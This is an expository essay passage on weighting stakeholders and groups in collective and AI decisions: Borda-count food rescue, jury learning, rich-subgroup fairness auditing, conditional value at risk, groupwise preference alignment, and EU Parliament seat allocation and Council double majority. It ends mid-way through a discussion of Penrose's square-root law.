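The Borda count is not a power mean of rewards. It has no exponent to adjust, and a participant's top choice gets the same points whether they prefer it strongly or slightly. A pantry's score also depends on which others are available. Suppose participants with 60% of the weight rank three pantries A, B, C, and the rest rank them B, C, A. For every 100 votes, A gets 120 points, B 140 and C 40, so B wins. If C is closed, A beats B by 60 to 40. A power mean can't reverse a ranking in this way, because each option's score depends only on its own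 rewards.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) bounds how much this loss of information can reduce the average reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward gap multiplied by β. The best option's average reward is then at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) times that of the Borda winner. The bound is about 2.2 at β = 1 and 5.1 at β = 5. It grows without limit as choices become more consistent, so it provides no guarantee for models that rank without randomness, such as the ones in Pittsburgh.

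### Who should count for more

Lee and colleagues explained the Borda count without using the words "democratic" or "equal", then asked whether all stakeholders' opinions should have the same weight. All but one participant thought the weight should depend on a person's role. The researchers averaged the proposed weights to get a total for each type of stakeholder, then divided that total evenly among the participants of that type. The last two columns of the table show the weight each type would have had under two simpler rules.

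| Type | Participants | Chosen weight | Weight per participant | If participants count equally | If types count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% | 13.0% | 25% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% | 34.8% | 25% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% | 26.1% | 25% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% | 26.1% | 25% |

Each person is a unit because the algorithm counts each person's ranking separately, but a person's weight depends on how many others share the same role. One member of staff counts as much as five people from recipient organisations or eight donors. If six more donors had joined, each donor's weight would have halved and nobody else's would have changed.

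The weights can decide the result. Suppose the staff and donors all prefer one of two pantries and everyone else prefers the other. The first pantry wins 57 to 43 with the weights the stakeholders chose, loses 9 to 14 if each participant counts equally, and ties if each stakeholder type counts equally.

Of 15 participants, 13 gave the staff the most weight, because the staff run the operation and know the whole system. Fourteen put donors last or tied for last, because donors play no part after handing over the food. The donors themselves agreed. Recipients got more weight than donors because they have to accept the donations, and volunteers did because they deal with both donors and recipients.

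These are largely reasons to trust someone's judgement. They would be poor reasons for applying these weights to people's welfare, since knowing the delivery routes doesn't make a dispatcher's own interests eight times as important as a donor's. A developer therefore shouldn't copy the weights into a power mean of rewards. The simulations by Pardeshi and colleagues used models from this study as rewards, but didn't use its weights.

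The largest weight also went to the organisation that runs the system. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) excludes the controlling organisation from the stakeholders in its model of collective control. Excluding the organisation's staff here would have given recipient organisations 44% of the weight, volunteers 35% and donors 20%. Lee and colleagues included the staff because they oversee the logistics and share many of the other stakeholders' goals. That argument is stronger for a charity than for a company that profits from the decisions.

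The people who ate the food had no weight. The nonprofit had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these clients knew too little about how the service worked, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Those organisations served between 20 and 500 clients a month, but each representative had the same three votes in 100.

The weights are uncertain because they came from so few people. The participants had replied to an email from the nonprofit, and all but one were white. Even if they had been a random sample, finding that 13 out of 15 put the staff first would be compatible with a share of anywhere from about 60% to 98% among all stakeholders. The order of the stakeholder types is more credible than the exact percentages. Averaging the proposals was also a weighting decision, since it counted each respondent equally, and only two of the six donors completed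 every session.

### Effects on distance and need

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had assigned over five months in 2018. The poverty and income figures are for the neighbourhoods of the receiving organisations' clients. The Gini coefficient here runs from 0, where every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
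|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Gini coefficient | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm sent food to needier areas without lengthening the drives. This was possible because the dispatchers tended to pick organisations they remembered from recent donations, even when others offered a better compromise between distance and need.

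Choosing at random among the available organisations gave a Gini coefficient of 32, so spreading the food more evenly didn't require the participants' models. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the models mattered, because random choices would roughly match the general mix of organisations, as the dispatchers' choices did.

The Gini coefficient also takes organisations as its units. If a pantry with 20 clients and one with 500 each get four donations, they count as perfectly equal, although the smaller pantry has 25 times as much food per client.

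The researchers did not repeat the test with other weights, so it doesn't show whether the 46% weight for staff made any difference. It may have made little, because the average model of every stakeholder type favoured short distances and needier recipients, and the types disagreed mainly about the balance between the two. The test was also a simulation that included only some of the dispatchers' real constraints, and it couldn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

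All the participants said that the nonprofit's openness and its inclusion of several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer. Most were glad that a dispatcher would still make the final choice from a list of 12 recommendations. But one volunteer who cared most about poverty and access to food saw that the staff's models gave these less weight. She still called the algorithm fair, because people had built it together, but she trusted the organisation less.

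The study shows that people with no programming experience can build models they recognise as their own, and that a small group can accept unequal weights. But these participants already agreed on the basic aims. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the method would work among people with polarised opinions, who would have more reason to dispute the weights.

### Seats on a simulated jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) leaves the weights to the developer but makes them explicit. Its example is a classifier that detects toxic comments. Developers usually train such a classifier on the majority's label for each comment, so the largest group of annotators prevails. With jury learning, the developer instead specifies the traits of the jurors who fill 12 seats, for example by reserving four seats for Black women or six for conservatives.

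A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, using the text and the annotator's traits and ID number. The training data contained 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from a pool of 17,280 annotators. For a new comment, the system fills each seat on a jury with a randomly drawn annotator who fits it, then averages the jury's predicted ratings. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of the averages. The system labels the comment toxic if the median is 1 or more.

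A group's weight is its share of the jury seats, regardless of how many annotators belong to it, and each member of the group is equally likely to be drawn. As in Pittsburgh, each person in a small group can count for more than each person in a large one. Opinions within a jury are averaged, with no inequality aversion.

The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. Suppose one group would rate a comment 0.6 on average and another would rate it 1.5. With six seats each, the jury's average is 1.05 and the comment counts as toxic. Moving one seat to the first group lowers the average to 0.975, and the comment no longer counts as toxic.

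Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse 16 of them. The original training data was 74% White, equivalent to about nine of the 12 seats, but the moderators gave White jurors only about three. Most said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted.

The moderators' juries changed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The comments whose labels changed were more divisive. Two random annotators disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

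The comparison changed both the weights and the prediction method, so the 13.6% is not due to the weights alone. When Gordon and colleagues kept the original annotators as the jury, their system predicted the average rating better than the standard classifier did, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41. Isolating the effect of the weights would require running the same system twice, once with a moderator's jury and once with a jury that mirrors the training data.

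A developer using the method can still leave out the people a decision affects most. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's makeup so that others can challenge it. They also allow the makeup, and so each group's weight, to vary by topic. For example, women can get extra seats when a comment concerns women.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) presents a newer model that predicts annotators' ratings at least as well and trains about twice as fast. Freedman's juries of personal reward models apply a similar idea to a language model's answers.

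### Explicit weights in later work

Later proposals often include stakeholder weights in a formula but say less about who should choose them. *Lark* (2025), a system of language-model agents that develops strategies for several stakeholders, uses a Borda count that gives each stakeholder an "influence weight". The paper's claim that this count is robust to strategic voting is doubtful. In the example with three pantries, the 60% who prefer A could falsely rank B last. A would then win with 120 points, against 100 for C and 80 for B. Lee and colleagues consider such tactics unlikely in Pittsburgh because each model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee.

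*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) lets groups influence which measures of an AI system's performance matter most. A group's weight can reflect its population size or its "institutional priority". *The Last Vote* (2025) calculates weights for seven groups, including regulators, industry and affected communities, from scores that depend partly on expertise and impact. A group's weight is proportional to e^u, where u is its score, so a group that scores 1 point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one that scores 3 points higher gets about 20 times. Whoever scores the groups' expertise can therefore greatly influence the result.

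Two other proposals are closer to the Pittsburgh approach. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a shared budget, citizens help to set the relative weights of joint deliberation and individual votes before the calculation starts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree in advance on a permitted range for each weight. Its weights apply to the aims of a discussion, such as diversity of views, rather than to groups of people.

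Some systems count everyone equally. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder by a vector of feature weights, scales the vectors to the same length and averages them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) applied such averaging to dilemmas about self-driving cars, using data from 1.3 million people who each answered about 14 questions.

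But Feffer and Heidari (2023) prove in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging with an equal weight per person lets a minority win less than its proportional share of disputes, and that the shortfall grows with the disagreement. We can picture each group's list of weights as an arrow and assume that questions are equally likely to point in any direction. If a minority of 30% has an arrow at 60 degrees to the majority's, it wins about 28% of the disputes. At 150 degrees it wins only about 13%, because the two arrows largely cancel and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction.

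A language model's rankings can favour some stakeholders even if nobody has set weights. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) measures this by having models rank five types of stakeholder and converting the ranks into Borda weights, where perfect balance would be 20% each. Alignment training significantly changed the weights that a Llama model gave to shareholders, customers and employees, but did not bring the five weights closer to balance.

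## Overlapping groups and fairness gerrymandering

In Pittsburgh each participant had a single role, but everyone has a race, a sex and an age. A rule can treat people equally on each of these traits separately and still favour only certain combinations. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, where race and sex are independent and each has two equally common values. The rule accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else.

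| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A rule can reject every black woman and every white man, yet have equal rejection rates for men and women, and for black and white people. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intends it.

A power mean over groups can miss the problem too. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, both sexes average 0.5 and so do both races. Whether the units are the sexes or the races, the score is 0.5 for every exponent p and any weights, the same as for a lottery that gives everyone an even chance of acceptance.

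### Why a finer partition is not enough

A developer could make each of the four combinations a unit, and the max-min objective would then score the rule at 0. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out that equal treatment of every combination also guarantees equal treatment on each trait separately. This follows because the rate for women, for example, is an average of the rates for black women and white women.

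This works for two traits, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no trait. Ten traits give 1,024 combinations and 18 give about 262,000. Many traits have more than two values. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey with six options for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for sexual orientation, which makes 2,520 combinations. Most datasets would have few or no people in many of them.

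Small cells can also hide a gap that is obvious in a large group. Suppose a company has 2,000 records in 100 equal cells, 50 of them women-only, and accepts women at a rate 5 percentage points below the overall rate. Each cell has only 20 records, so a single decision changes its acceptance rate by 5 points. The gap is therefore clear across all 1,000 women but not in any one cell.

An auditor therefore has to check large and small groups at once. If groups are defined by requiring, excluding or ignoring each of ten yes-or-no traits, there are 59,049 possible groups, and each person belongs to 1,024 of them. Because the groups overlap, their shares of the population add up to 1,024 instead of 1, so weighting groups by size no longer has its usual meaning.

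### Disparity multiplied by size

Kearns and colleagues give size a different role. They call a classifier γ-fair if every group g in a chosen class satisfies

(share of the population in g) × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

In the two-by-two example, black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the product is 0.125, compared with zero for women as a whole.

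The product is the number of acceptances a group is missing, divided by the total population. In a population of 1,000, the 250 black women have 125 fewer acceptances than the overall rate would give them, so the product is 125/1,000, or 0.125. Each missing acceptance counts the same, however badly the group fares. If the overall rate is 50%, rejecting all ten members of one group counts as much as accepting 49% of a group of 500, because each group is missing five acceptances.

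Small groups therefore get little protection. If γ is 0.01, the rate for a group that makes up half the population can differ from the overall rate by 2 percentage points, and the rate for a group that makes up a tenth can differ by 10. A classifier could reject every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population and still pass.

The reason for this discount is statistical. Any imperfect classifier treats the group of people it misclassifies terribly, so a definition that protected every conceivable group would be impossible to satisfy. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that simple functions of protected traits can describe, and discount the small ones because data about them are scarce. With the discount, the data an auditor needs to check all 2^d combinations of d traits grow only in proportion to d. The formula treats members of small groups as if they mattered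 less, although the statistical argument gives no reason to think they do.

### Auditing as a prediction problem

Even with enough data, checking every group soon takes too long. Kearns and colleagues show that an auditor can instead look for a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from protected traits. In the two-by-two example, sex alone predicts the decision correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance, but the rule "rejected if a black woman, otherwise accepted" is right 75% of the time.

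If the classifier accepts half of all people, a group whose size-discounted disparity is γ gives a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions correctly with probability 1/2 + 2γ. Conversely, any rule that predicts them better than chance picks out a group that the classifier treats differently. Finding such a group is therefore equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In that task, a learner must find a rule in a given class that beats chance whenever some rule in the class does so by a sufficient margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to be perfect.

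This equivalence implies that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm always succeeds at the task, even for groups defined by combinations of yes-or-no traits. But common methods such as regression and boosting often find good predictors anyway, so they can serve as auditors. Anyone can check a badly treated group that such an auditor finds, but there may still be one when it finds none.

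### The learner and the auditor

To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest sum of prediction errors and fairness penalties. The auditor finds the group with the largest size-discounted disparity and, if that disparity exceeds γ, puts the whole penalty on that group. The learner then treats this group better, which may leave another group with the largest disparity, and the process repeats. The final system picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

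The group-robust method of Ramesh and colleagues has a similar structure, but its second player only reweights a fixed list of countries, while the auditor searches for groups nobody has listed. One version of the auditor's game provably comes close to the most accurate fair classifier in a reasonable number of rounds, if both players can solve their learning problems exactly. Kearns and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves and the guarantee holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

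The test used records of 1,994 US communities. The learner could use 122 features to predict whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. The auditor had 18 features, mostly about racial makeup and incomes by race. It could define a group by choosing any weights for these features and a cut-off for their weighted sum. Unfairness was measured in false positives, meaning low-crime communities that the classifier labeled high-crime. A group's size was the share of all communities that were both in the group and low-crime.

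Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. By varying γ, Kearns and colleagues obtained results ranging from an error rate of about 0.21 with no measured unfairness to 0.12 with a size-discounted disparity of 0.025. A disparity of 0.025 could mean a 10-point gap for a group whose low-crime members are 25% of all communities, or a 50-point gap if they are 5%. Always predicting low crime would give an error rate of 0.30, so reducing the disparity from 0.025 to zero lost about half of the classifier's improvement over that baseline.

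The "no unfairness" result means that a regression-based auditor found none on the classifier's training records, so it doesn't show how the classifier would treat new communities. The audit also counts each community once, whatever its population, so it measures fairness between places rather than between people.

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, a follow-up by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), reported more encouraging results. On four datasets, the algorithm generally converged quickly and made large gains in fairness with a mild loss of accuracy. Classifiers trained to be fair on one trait at a time still treated some subgroups very unequally, so the problem in the two-by-two example also arises in practice.

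The approach remains a standard reference. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) calls it seminal but uses exact optimisation instead of a heuristic search. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) keeps the two-player game but needs only one adversary for any number of groups. It protects only sets of subgroups that are chosen in advance and are not small.

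### When every large enough subset is a group

A classifier that rejects everyone satisfies the γ-fair definition perfectly, because all groups then have the same acceptance rate. A max-min objective doesn't have this flaw, because it raises the average reward of the worst-served group instead of narrowing gaps. But its result depends on which groups are listed, and adding groups can lower the minimum but never raise it.

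The longest possible list includes every subset that makes up at least a minimum share s of the population. The subset with the lowest average reward is then the worst-off share s of people, because adding anyone better off would raise the average. The objective is therefore that subset's average reward. In finance, this measure is called conditional value at risk, the average result in the worst share s of cases. It equals the plain average when s is 100%, and the lowest individual reward when s is one person's share of the population.

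In the population of 100 people, policy X gives 20 people a reward of 2 and everyone else 8. If s is at least 0.2, the worst-off share includes all 20, and the rest of that share is people with 8, so X scores 8 − 1.2/s. Policy Y always scores 6.

| Minimum share s | Score of X | Score of Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.8 | 6 | X |
| 80% | 6.5 | 6 | X |
| 60% | 6 | 6 | tie |
| 40% | 5 | 6 | Y |
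| 20% or less | 2 | 6 | Y |

X wins only if the minimum share exceeds 60%. No partition can now hide the 20 people, whereas the partition into R+T and S hid them whatever the exponent and weights.

The size floor does the same job as the weights. The score is the same as if an opponent reweighted the population to make it as low as possible, but could give no person more than 1/s times an equal share. At s = 0.6 the limit is 1.67 times an equal share, so the opponent can give the 20 people in T at most a third of the total weight. A third is also the weight on T at which Y overtakes X in the plain average of the groups R+S and T. By setting the floor, a developer chooses how much T can count, even without knowing that T exists.

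The floor also determines how much inequality goes unpenalized. At s = 40%, a policy that gives everyone a reward of 5 scores the same as X, although X leaves 20 people with 2. Averaging the rewards of the worst-off 40% hides inequality among them, just as averaging hides it within any other group. A developer who wants to penalize inequality among the worst off has to lower the floor or combine it with an exponent below 1.

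### A planner against an opponent

Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, derives several objectives by limiting such an opponent. Cousins starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose a society without knowing their place in it. A planner designs the society, and the opponent then sets the weights, which are the planner's chances of becoming each member.

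As in agnostic federated learning, the objective is max-min if any weights are permitted and the plain average if only one set is. If each person must keep at least a fraction γ of a fixed weight, the planner maximises γ times the average plus (1 − γ) times the minimum. Under this rule, X scores 2 + 4.8γ and beats Y if γ is above 0.83. Ramesh and colleagues' compromise between fixed and adaptive country weights has the same form.

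The opponent might instead have a fixed list of weights and choose only who gets each one. The worst-off person then gets the largest weight, the next worst-off the second largest, and so on. Economists call this a generalised Gini objective. Conditional value at risk is a special case that gives equal weights to the worst-off share and zero to everyone else. To produce a power mean, the planner must not only limit the weights but also value rewards on a nonlinear scale, such as the logarithm, which leads to the geometric mean.

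These milder opponents are partly a reply to Robert Nozick's criticism that Rawls's theory is too averse to risk. With a floor of 20%, a policy that gives everyone 2.1 beats X, although 80 people lose 5.9 each and the other 20 gain only 0.1 each. With a floor of 40%, X scores higher, 5 to 2.1. A higher floor makes the objective less conservative, but it also means that larger groups can be overlooked.

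### Noise in small groups

Low floors also make the objective sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a policy really gives everyone a reward of 6, but the measurements have a standard deviation of 2. The fifth of the population with the lowest measurements will seem to average about 3.2, while a group of 20 people chosen before the measurements would usually average between 5.1 and 6.9. An objective based on the people with the lowest measured rewards can therefore rank a policy lower because the developer measured its rewards less accurately. This is another reason to define groups by traits that people have before the system makes its decisions.

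Even predefined groups can be too small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the resolution limit as the point at which the uncertainty about a gap exceeds the gap. In one of its tests, 4,522 training records from the Adult Income dataset contained 228 combinations of traits, an average of 19.9 records each. The fairness measure compared only people with a positive label, an average of 4.9 per group, so changing one decision could move a group's rate by about 20 percentage points.

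Its remedy counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If the 95% confidence interval for a gap runs from 5 to 55 points, the gap counts as 5, and if the interval includes zero, it counts as zero. During training, a smooth version of this rule penalises gaps mainly when they exceed about two standard errors.

The threshold made a large difference on German Credit, which had 500 training records and 32 subgroups. Almost no gap there was statistically significant, so the gaps may not have existed. With a strong fairness penalty, the method kept its prediction loss at about 0.53, the same as without any penalty. Without the threshold, correcting the gaps raised the loss to about 0.69, which is what a model would get by giving every outcome a 50% chance.

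On Adult Income, where some gaps were significant, the researchers compared methods that at least halved the measured unfairness. Their method had a loss of 0.383, compared with 0.411 for one that penalized all gaps. They tested only tabular data with at most a few hundred groups, and they measured fairness with the same score their method was designed to improve.

Like the size discount in the γ-fair definition, the statistical threshold disadvantages small groups, because a real gap goes uncorrected when there is too little data to confirm it. Under the γ-fair definition, a group a tenth as large can have a gap ten times as wide, however much data there is. The statistical threshold is only about three times as wide for such a group, and it shrinks as data accumulate. A developer who discounts small groups only because the evidence is weak should prefer the statistical rule, since it no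 longer allows a gap once the evidence for it is strong.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which moves a small group's estimate towards the overall average. Suppose the overall average is 6, a group averages 2, and the overall average counts as much as 20 observations. The estimate is then 5.2 for a group of five and about 2.7 for a group of 100, so here too a group's size determines how much its bad results count. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes a measure that combines shrinkage with conditional value at risk to detect gerrymandering in how a model explains its decisions.

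### Who lists the attributes

An auditor can search millions of combinations of traits, but only traits that have been listed as protected. Kearns and colleagues cite a 2017 ProPublica investigation of Facebook's hate speech rules, which protected any group defined by a combination of listed traits. The rules protected white men because race and sex were listed, but not black children, because age wasn't. In their own experiment, Kearns and colleagues used 18 attributes related to race, and acknowledged that others, such as those concerning gender, arguably deserved protection too.

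*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* objects that the method gives no rule for when to stop adding traits. Stopping at single traits has no good moral justification, but requiring equality across a thousand or more combinations could make the best permitted classifier much worse or rule out every classifier. The size discount partly answers this objection, because groups defined by more traits eventually become too small to matter. But the stopping point then depends on group size, and some of the people who most need protection belong to very small groups.

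Conditional value at risk doesn't require a list of groups. If the worst-off 20% average at least 5, then so does every group with 20% of the population or more, including groups nobody has thought of. This is valuable because demographic labels explain little of the disagreement between annotators, so even a very long list of combinations could miss most of the inequality. But the developer must know each person's reward, which takes far more data to estimate than a group's average. The guarantee also doesn't cover groups smaller than 20%, which can average less than 5.

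### Judging each group by its own best result

Max-min objectives are conservative because a group that is hard to serve can determine the result, even when other groups could easily do much better. Researchers in multi-group learning instead look for a single predictor that does nearly as well for each group on a list of overlapping groups as the best predictor for that group alone.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies this standard to preferences between a language model's answers. Each user belongs to one or more listed groups and compares two candidate answers to the same prompt. The algorithm keeps a weight and a lottery over the answers for each group. A user receives a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries, and each comparison updates all of those lotteries. Keeping one lottery per group is more complicated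 than learning one for every pattern of memberships, but it avoids dividing users among as many as 2^K patterns for K groups, with few users in each.

The result is a single policy that no fixed lottery can beat by more than a small margin in any listed group's average comparisons. This margin depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as groups are added. It depends much more on group size, since a group with 1% of users needs about ten times as many total comparisons as one with 10% to get the same margin.

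Brodkey and colleagues measured success by distortion, the average reward a group would get from its best fixed lottery divided by what it gets from the policy. They first used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age, gender and working from home. Under their method, the worst group's distortion was 1.08, so it received about 93% of its benchmark. Under a standard method that learned one lottery for everyone, the worst group's distortion was 1.28, or 78% of its benchmark. Choosing a coffee uniformly at random gave the worst group a better result, 1.12, because the single lottery improved the average at some groups' expense. In a second test, a language model with 16 different personas rated six answers to why the sky is blue, and the worst group's distortion was 1.07 under their method and 1.36 under the standard one.

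As in the test with five countries, these gains come from giving different people different answers. If everyone had to receive the same answer, the developer would still have to decide how much each group counts. The guarantee covers only the listed groups, so good averages for women and for black users don't ensure a good result for black women unless that group is listed too.

The algorithm chose among a few fixed options and did not train a language model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) did fine-tune language models, using balanced sets of feedback from different demographic groups, and reported substantial variation within the groups. If each group has its own version of the model, it is unclear which version should answer someone who belongs to several groups. Brodkey and colleagues' mixture of lotteries offers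 one solution, but extending it from six prepared answers to everything a language model might write would require a way to learn and combine whole policies.

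## Seats and votes in the European Union

The European Union's official statistics count each resident in exactly one of 27 member states, so the partition is clear and the dispute is about the weights. Germany has about 160 times as many people as Malta. Weighting states equally would therefore give one person in Malta about 160 times the weight of one in Germany, while weighting them by population would give Malta less than one of the 720 seats in the European Parliament. The Union compromises by setting seats in Parliament between these extremes and by usually requiring a majority of both states and people in the Council, where ministers from the national governments vote.

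### Seats in Parliament

The Treaty on European Union (EUR-Lex) gives each state between 6 and 96 seats in the European Parliament and limits Parliament to 750 members plus its President. It also requires degressive proportionality. The European Council (2023) defines this to mean that a larger population entitles a state to more seats, but each of its members must represent more citizens than a member from a smaller state. The comparison uses seat numbers before rounding.

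Germany has 96 seats and Malta has 6. With the population figures in *Power Compromise* (Pukelsheim and Grimmett, 2024), this is about 866,700 citizens per seat in Germany and 86,800 in Malta. Across all 27 states, the number of citizens per seat rises at every step from the smallest state to the largest, even after rounding. But many other allocations would also meet this condition. EU leaders have always settled the numbers for one parliamentary term at a time, without an agreed formula.

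Müller (2024), in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*, argues that small states should have extra seats because members of Parliament link national and European debates. Making that link requires seats for a country's main parties, in government and in opposition, and a state with one seat could send only one party. This argument supports a minimum number of seats, but it doesn't show that a Maltese citizen's interests matter ten times as much as a German's.

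### A fixed base plus a proportional part

In 2011 a group of experts, meeting at the request of Parliament's constitutional affairs committee, recommended a formula that became known as the Cambridge Compromise. *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise* (2011) praises its transparency. Every state gets the same number of base seats, and population determines the rest. For the current Parliament, Pukelsheim and Grimmett calculate that a state with n citizens would get

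seats = 5 + n/754,000, rounded up, with a maximum of 96

Malta, with 520,971 citizens, gets 5.7 seats, which rounds up to 6. Germany would get 116 without the cap. The formula is degressive because the five base seats are shared among fewer people in a small state. Rounding up also helps small states because it adds about half a seat on average, whatever a state's size.

Apart from the rounding and the cap, this is a mixture of group-equal and size-proportional weighting. The base uses 135 of the 720 seats, so the formula divides 19% of the total weight equally among states and the rest in proportion to population. The same mixture would give groups of 80 and 20 people weights of about 0.74 and 0.26.

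| State | Population (millions) | Exactly proportional | Current seats | Cambridge Compromise | Power Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83.2 | 133.9 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| France | 67.8 | 109.1 | 81 | 95 | 82 |
| Poland | 37.7 | 60.6 | 53 | 55 | 52 |
| Netherlands | 17.7 | 28.5 | 31 | 29 | 31 |
| Bulgaria | 6.8 | 11.0 | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| Malta | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The cap gives Germany only one more seat than France, although Germany has 15 million more people. The Cambridge Compromise would move 33 seats between states, mostly from small and medium-sized ones to France, Italy and Spain. *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018) calls such losses of seats a major political obstacle.

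The Power Compromise, in the last column, moves only seven seats. Its formula is

seats = 4 + n^0.8095/28,321, rounded up

The exponent here applies to population and is unrelated to the exponent p, which applies to rewards. Raising populations to a power below 1 shrinks large ones proportionally more. Pukelsheim and Grimmett choose the lowest exponent that still gives Germany 96 seats. They admit that the adjusted populations have no reasonable interpretation, since 520,971 Maltese become 42,439 "units". The three numbers in the formula come from the floor, the cap and the size of Parliament, so they are not based on an independent view of how much a person in each state should count. In *A power-weighted variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise* (2011), Grimmett, Oelbermann and Pukelsheim had suggested an earlier version as a possible transition to the simpler formula.

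### Proposals for the 2029 election

The European Council asked Parliament to propose a permanent method by the end of 2026 and, if possible, an updated allocation by the end of 2027. A European Parliament committee had already called for a method that would survive changes in population and membership, in a draft report from January 2024. Committee members proposed amendments the next month. Parltrack's *2023/2104(INL) Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament* lists no later event and gives the report's status as awaiting a committee decision.

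Müller's proposal would favour small and medium-sized states even more, but prevent this from distorting the balance between parties. Each state would get seats in proportion to the square root of its population, with a minimum of six. Another 75 to 100 seats would go to candidates on EU-wide party lists, allocated so that each European party's total matches its share of the vote.

In Müller's example of a 200-seat parliament, party A wins 35% of the vote and party B wins 33%, but B does better in over-represented states and gets 60 national seats to A's 56. A gets 9 of the 20 EU-wide seats and B gets 1, so A finishes ahead by 65 to 61. Small states keep their extra members, but votes cast there no longer help a party more than votes cast elsewhere. This works only if there are enough EU-wide seats. With seven instead of 20, B would still finish one seat ahead.

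The proposal uses unequal weights for countries and equal weights for voters in the same parliament. Without EU-wide lists, enlargement would make the inequality between voters harder to defend. Müller estimates that, under the square-root rule with a minimum of six seats, the largest state would have 12.8 times as many citizens per seat as the smallest in today's Union, and 25.8 times as many in a Union of 40 states.

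### The Council's double majority

The Council applies the two weightings as separate tests. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a proposal normally passes if at least 55% of states (15 of the 27) support it and those states contain at least 65% of the population. Germany makes up 3.7% of the total in the first test. Its share in the second was 18.49% for votes in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Updating of EU Member States' population figures for calculating qualified majority voting* (2024).

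A proposal can fail on either test. The 13 smallest states have less than 10% of the population, but if they all vote against a proposal, only 14 states remain, which is too few to pass it. Germany, France and Italy have 47% of the population, enough to make a proposal fail the population test, but blocking it takes at least four states, so they need one more, which could be as small as Malta.

An AI developer could copy this structure by requiring a policy to reach one threshold when groups count equally and another when individuals count equally. A high score on one test could not make up for failing the other. If more than one policy passed both tests, the developer would still need a rule for choosing between them.

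Small states often prefer unanimity, which still applies to most foreign policy decisions. Unanimity makes population irrelevant, much as the max-min objective makes weights irrelevant. In September 2026, 11 governments called for an end to obstructive vetoes in foreign policy. *Expanding EU majority voting is in the interest of small member states* (Müller, 2026) points out that the 11 included six of the nine largest states and only two of the nine smallest.

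Müller argues that small states have little to fear from majority voting. In the Council's public votes in 2025/26, size did not seem to be a key factor in who lost, and Spain and Germany were among the states outvoted most often after Hungary. But Müller acknowledges that governments usually vote only once a majority is already secure. A small state that gave in during negotiations and then voted yes would not be counted among the losers.

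### Penrose's square-root law

Degressive weights also have a mathematical defence, which starts from the influence of a single voter. Lionel Penrose (1946) set it out in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting*. Suppose the members of each group vote yes or no, and a representative then casts the group's vote for whichever side won. A member's vote decides what the group does only if everyone else in the group is evenly split. If n is odd and all votes are independent coin tosses, the probability of this is

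C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^(n − 1) ≈ √(2/(πn))

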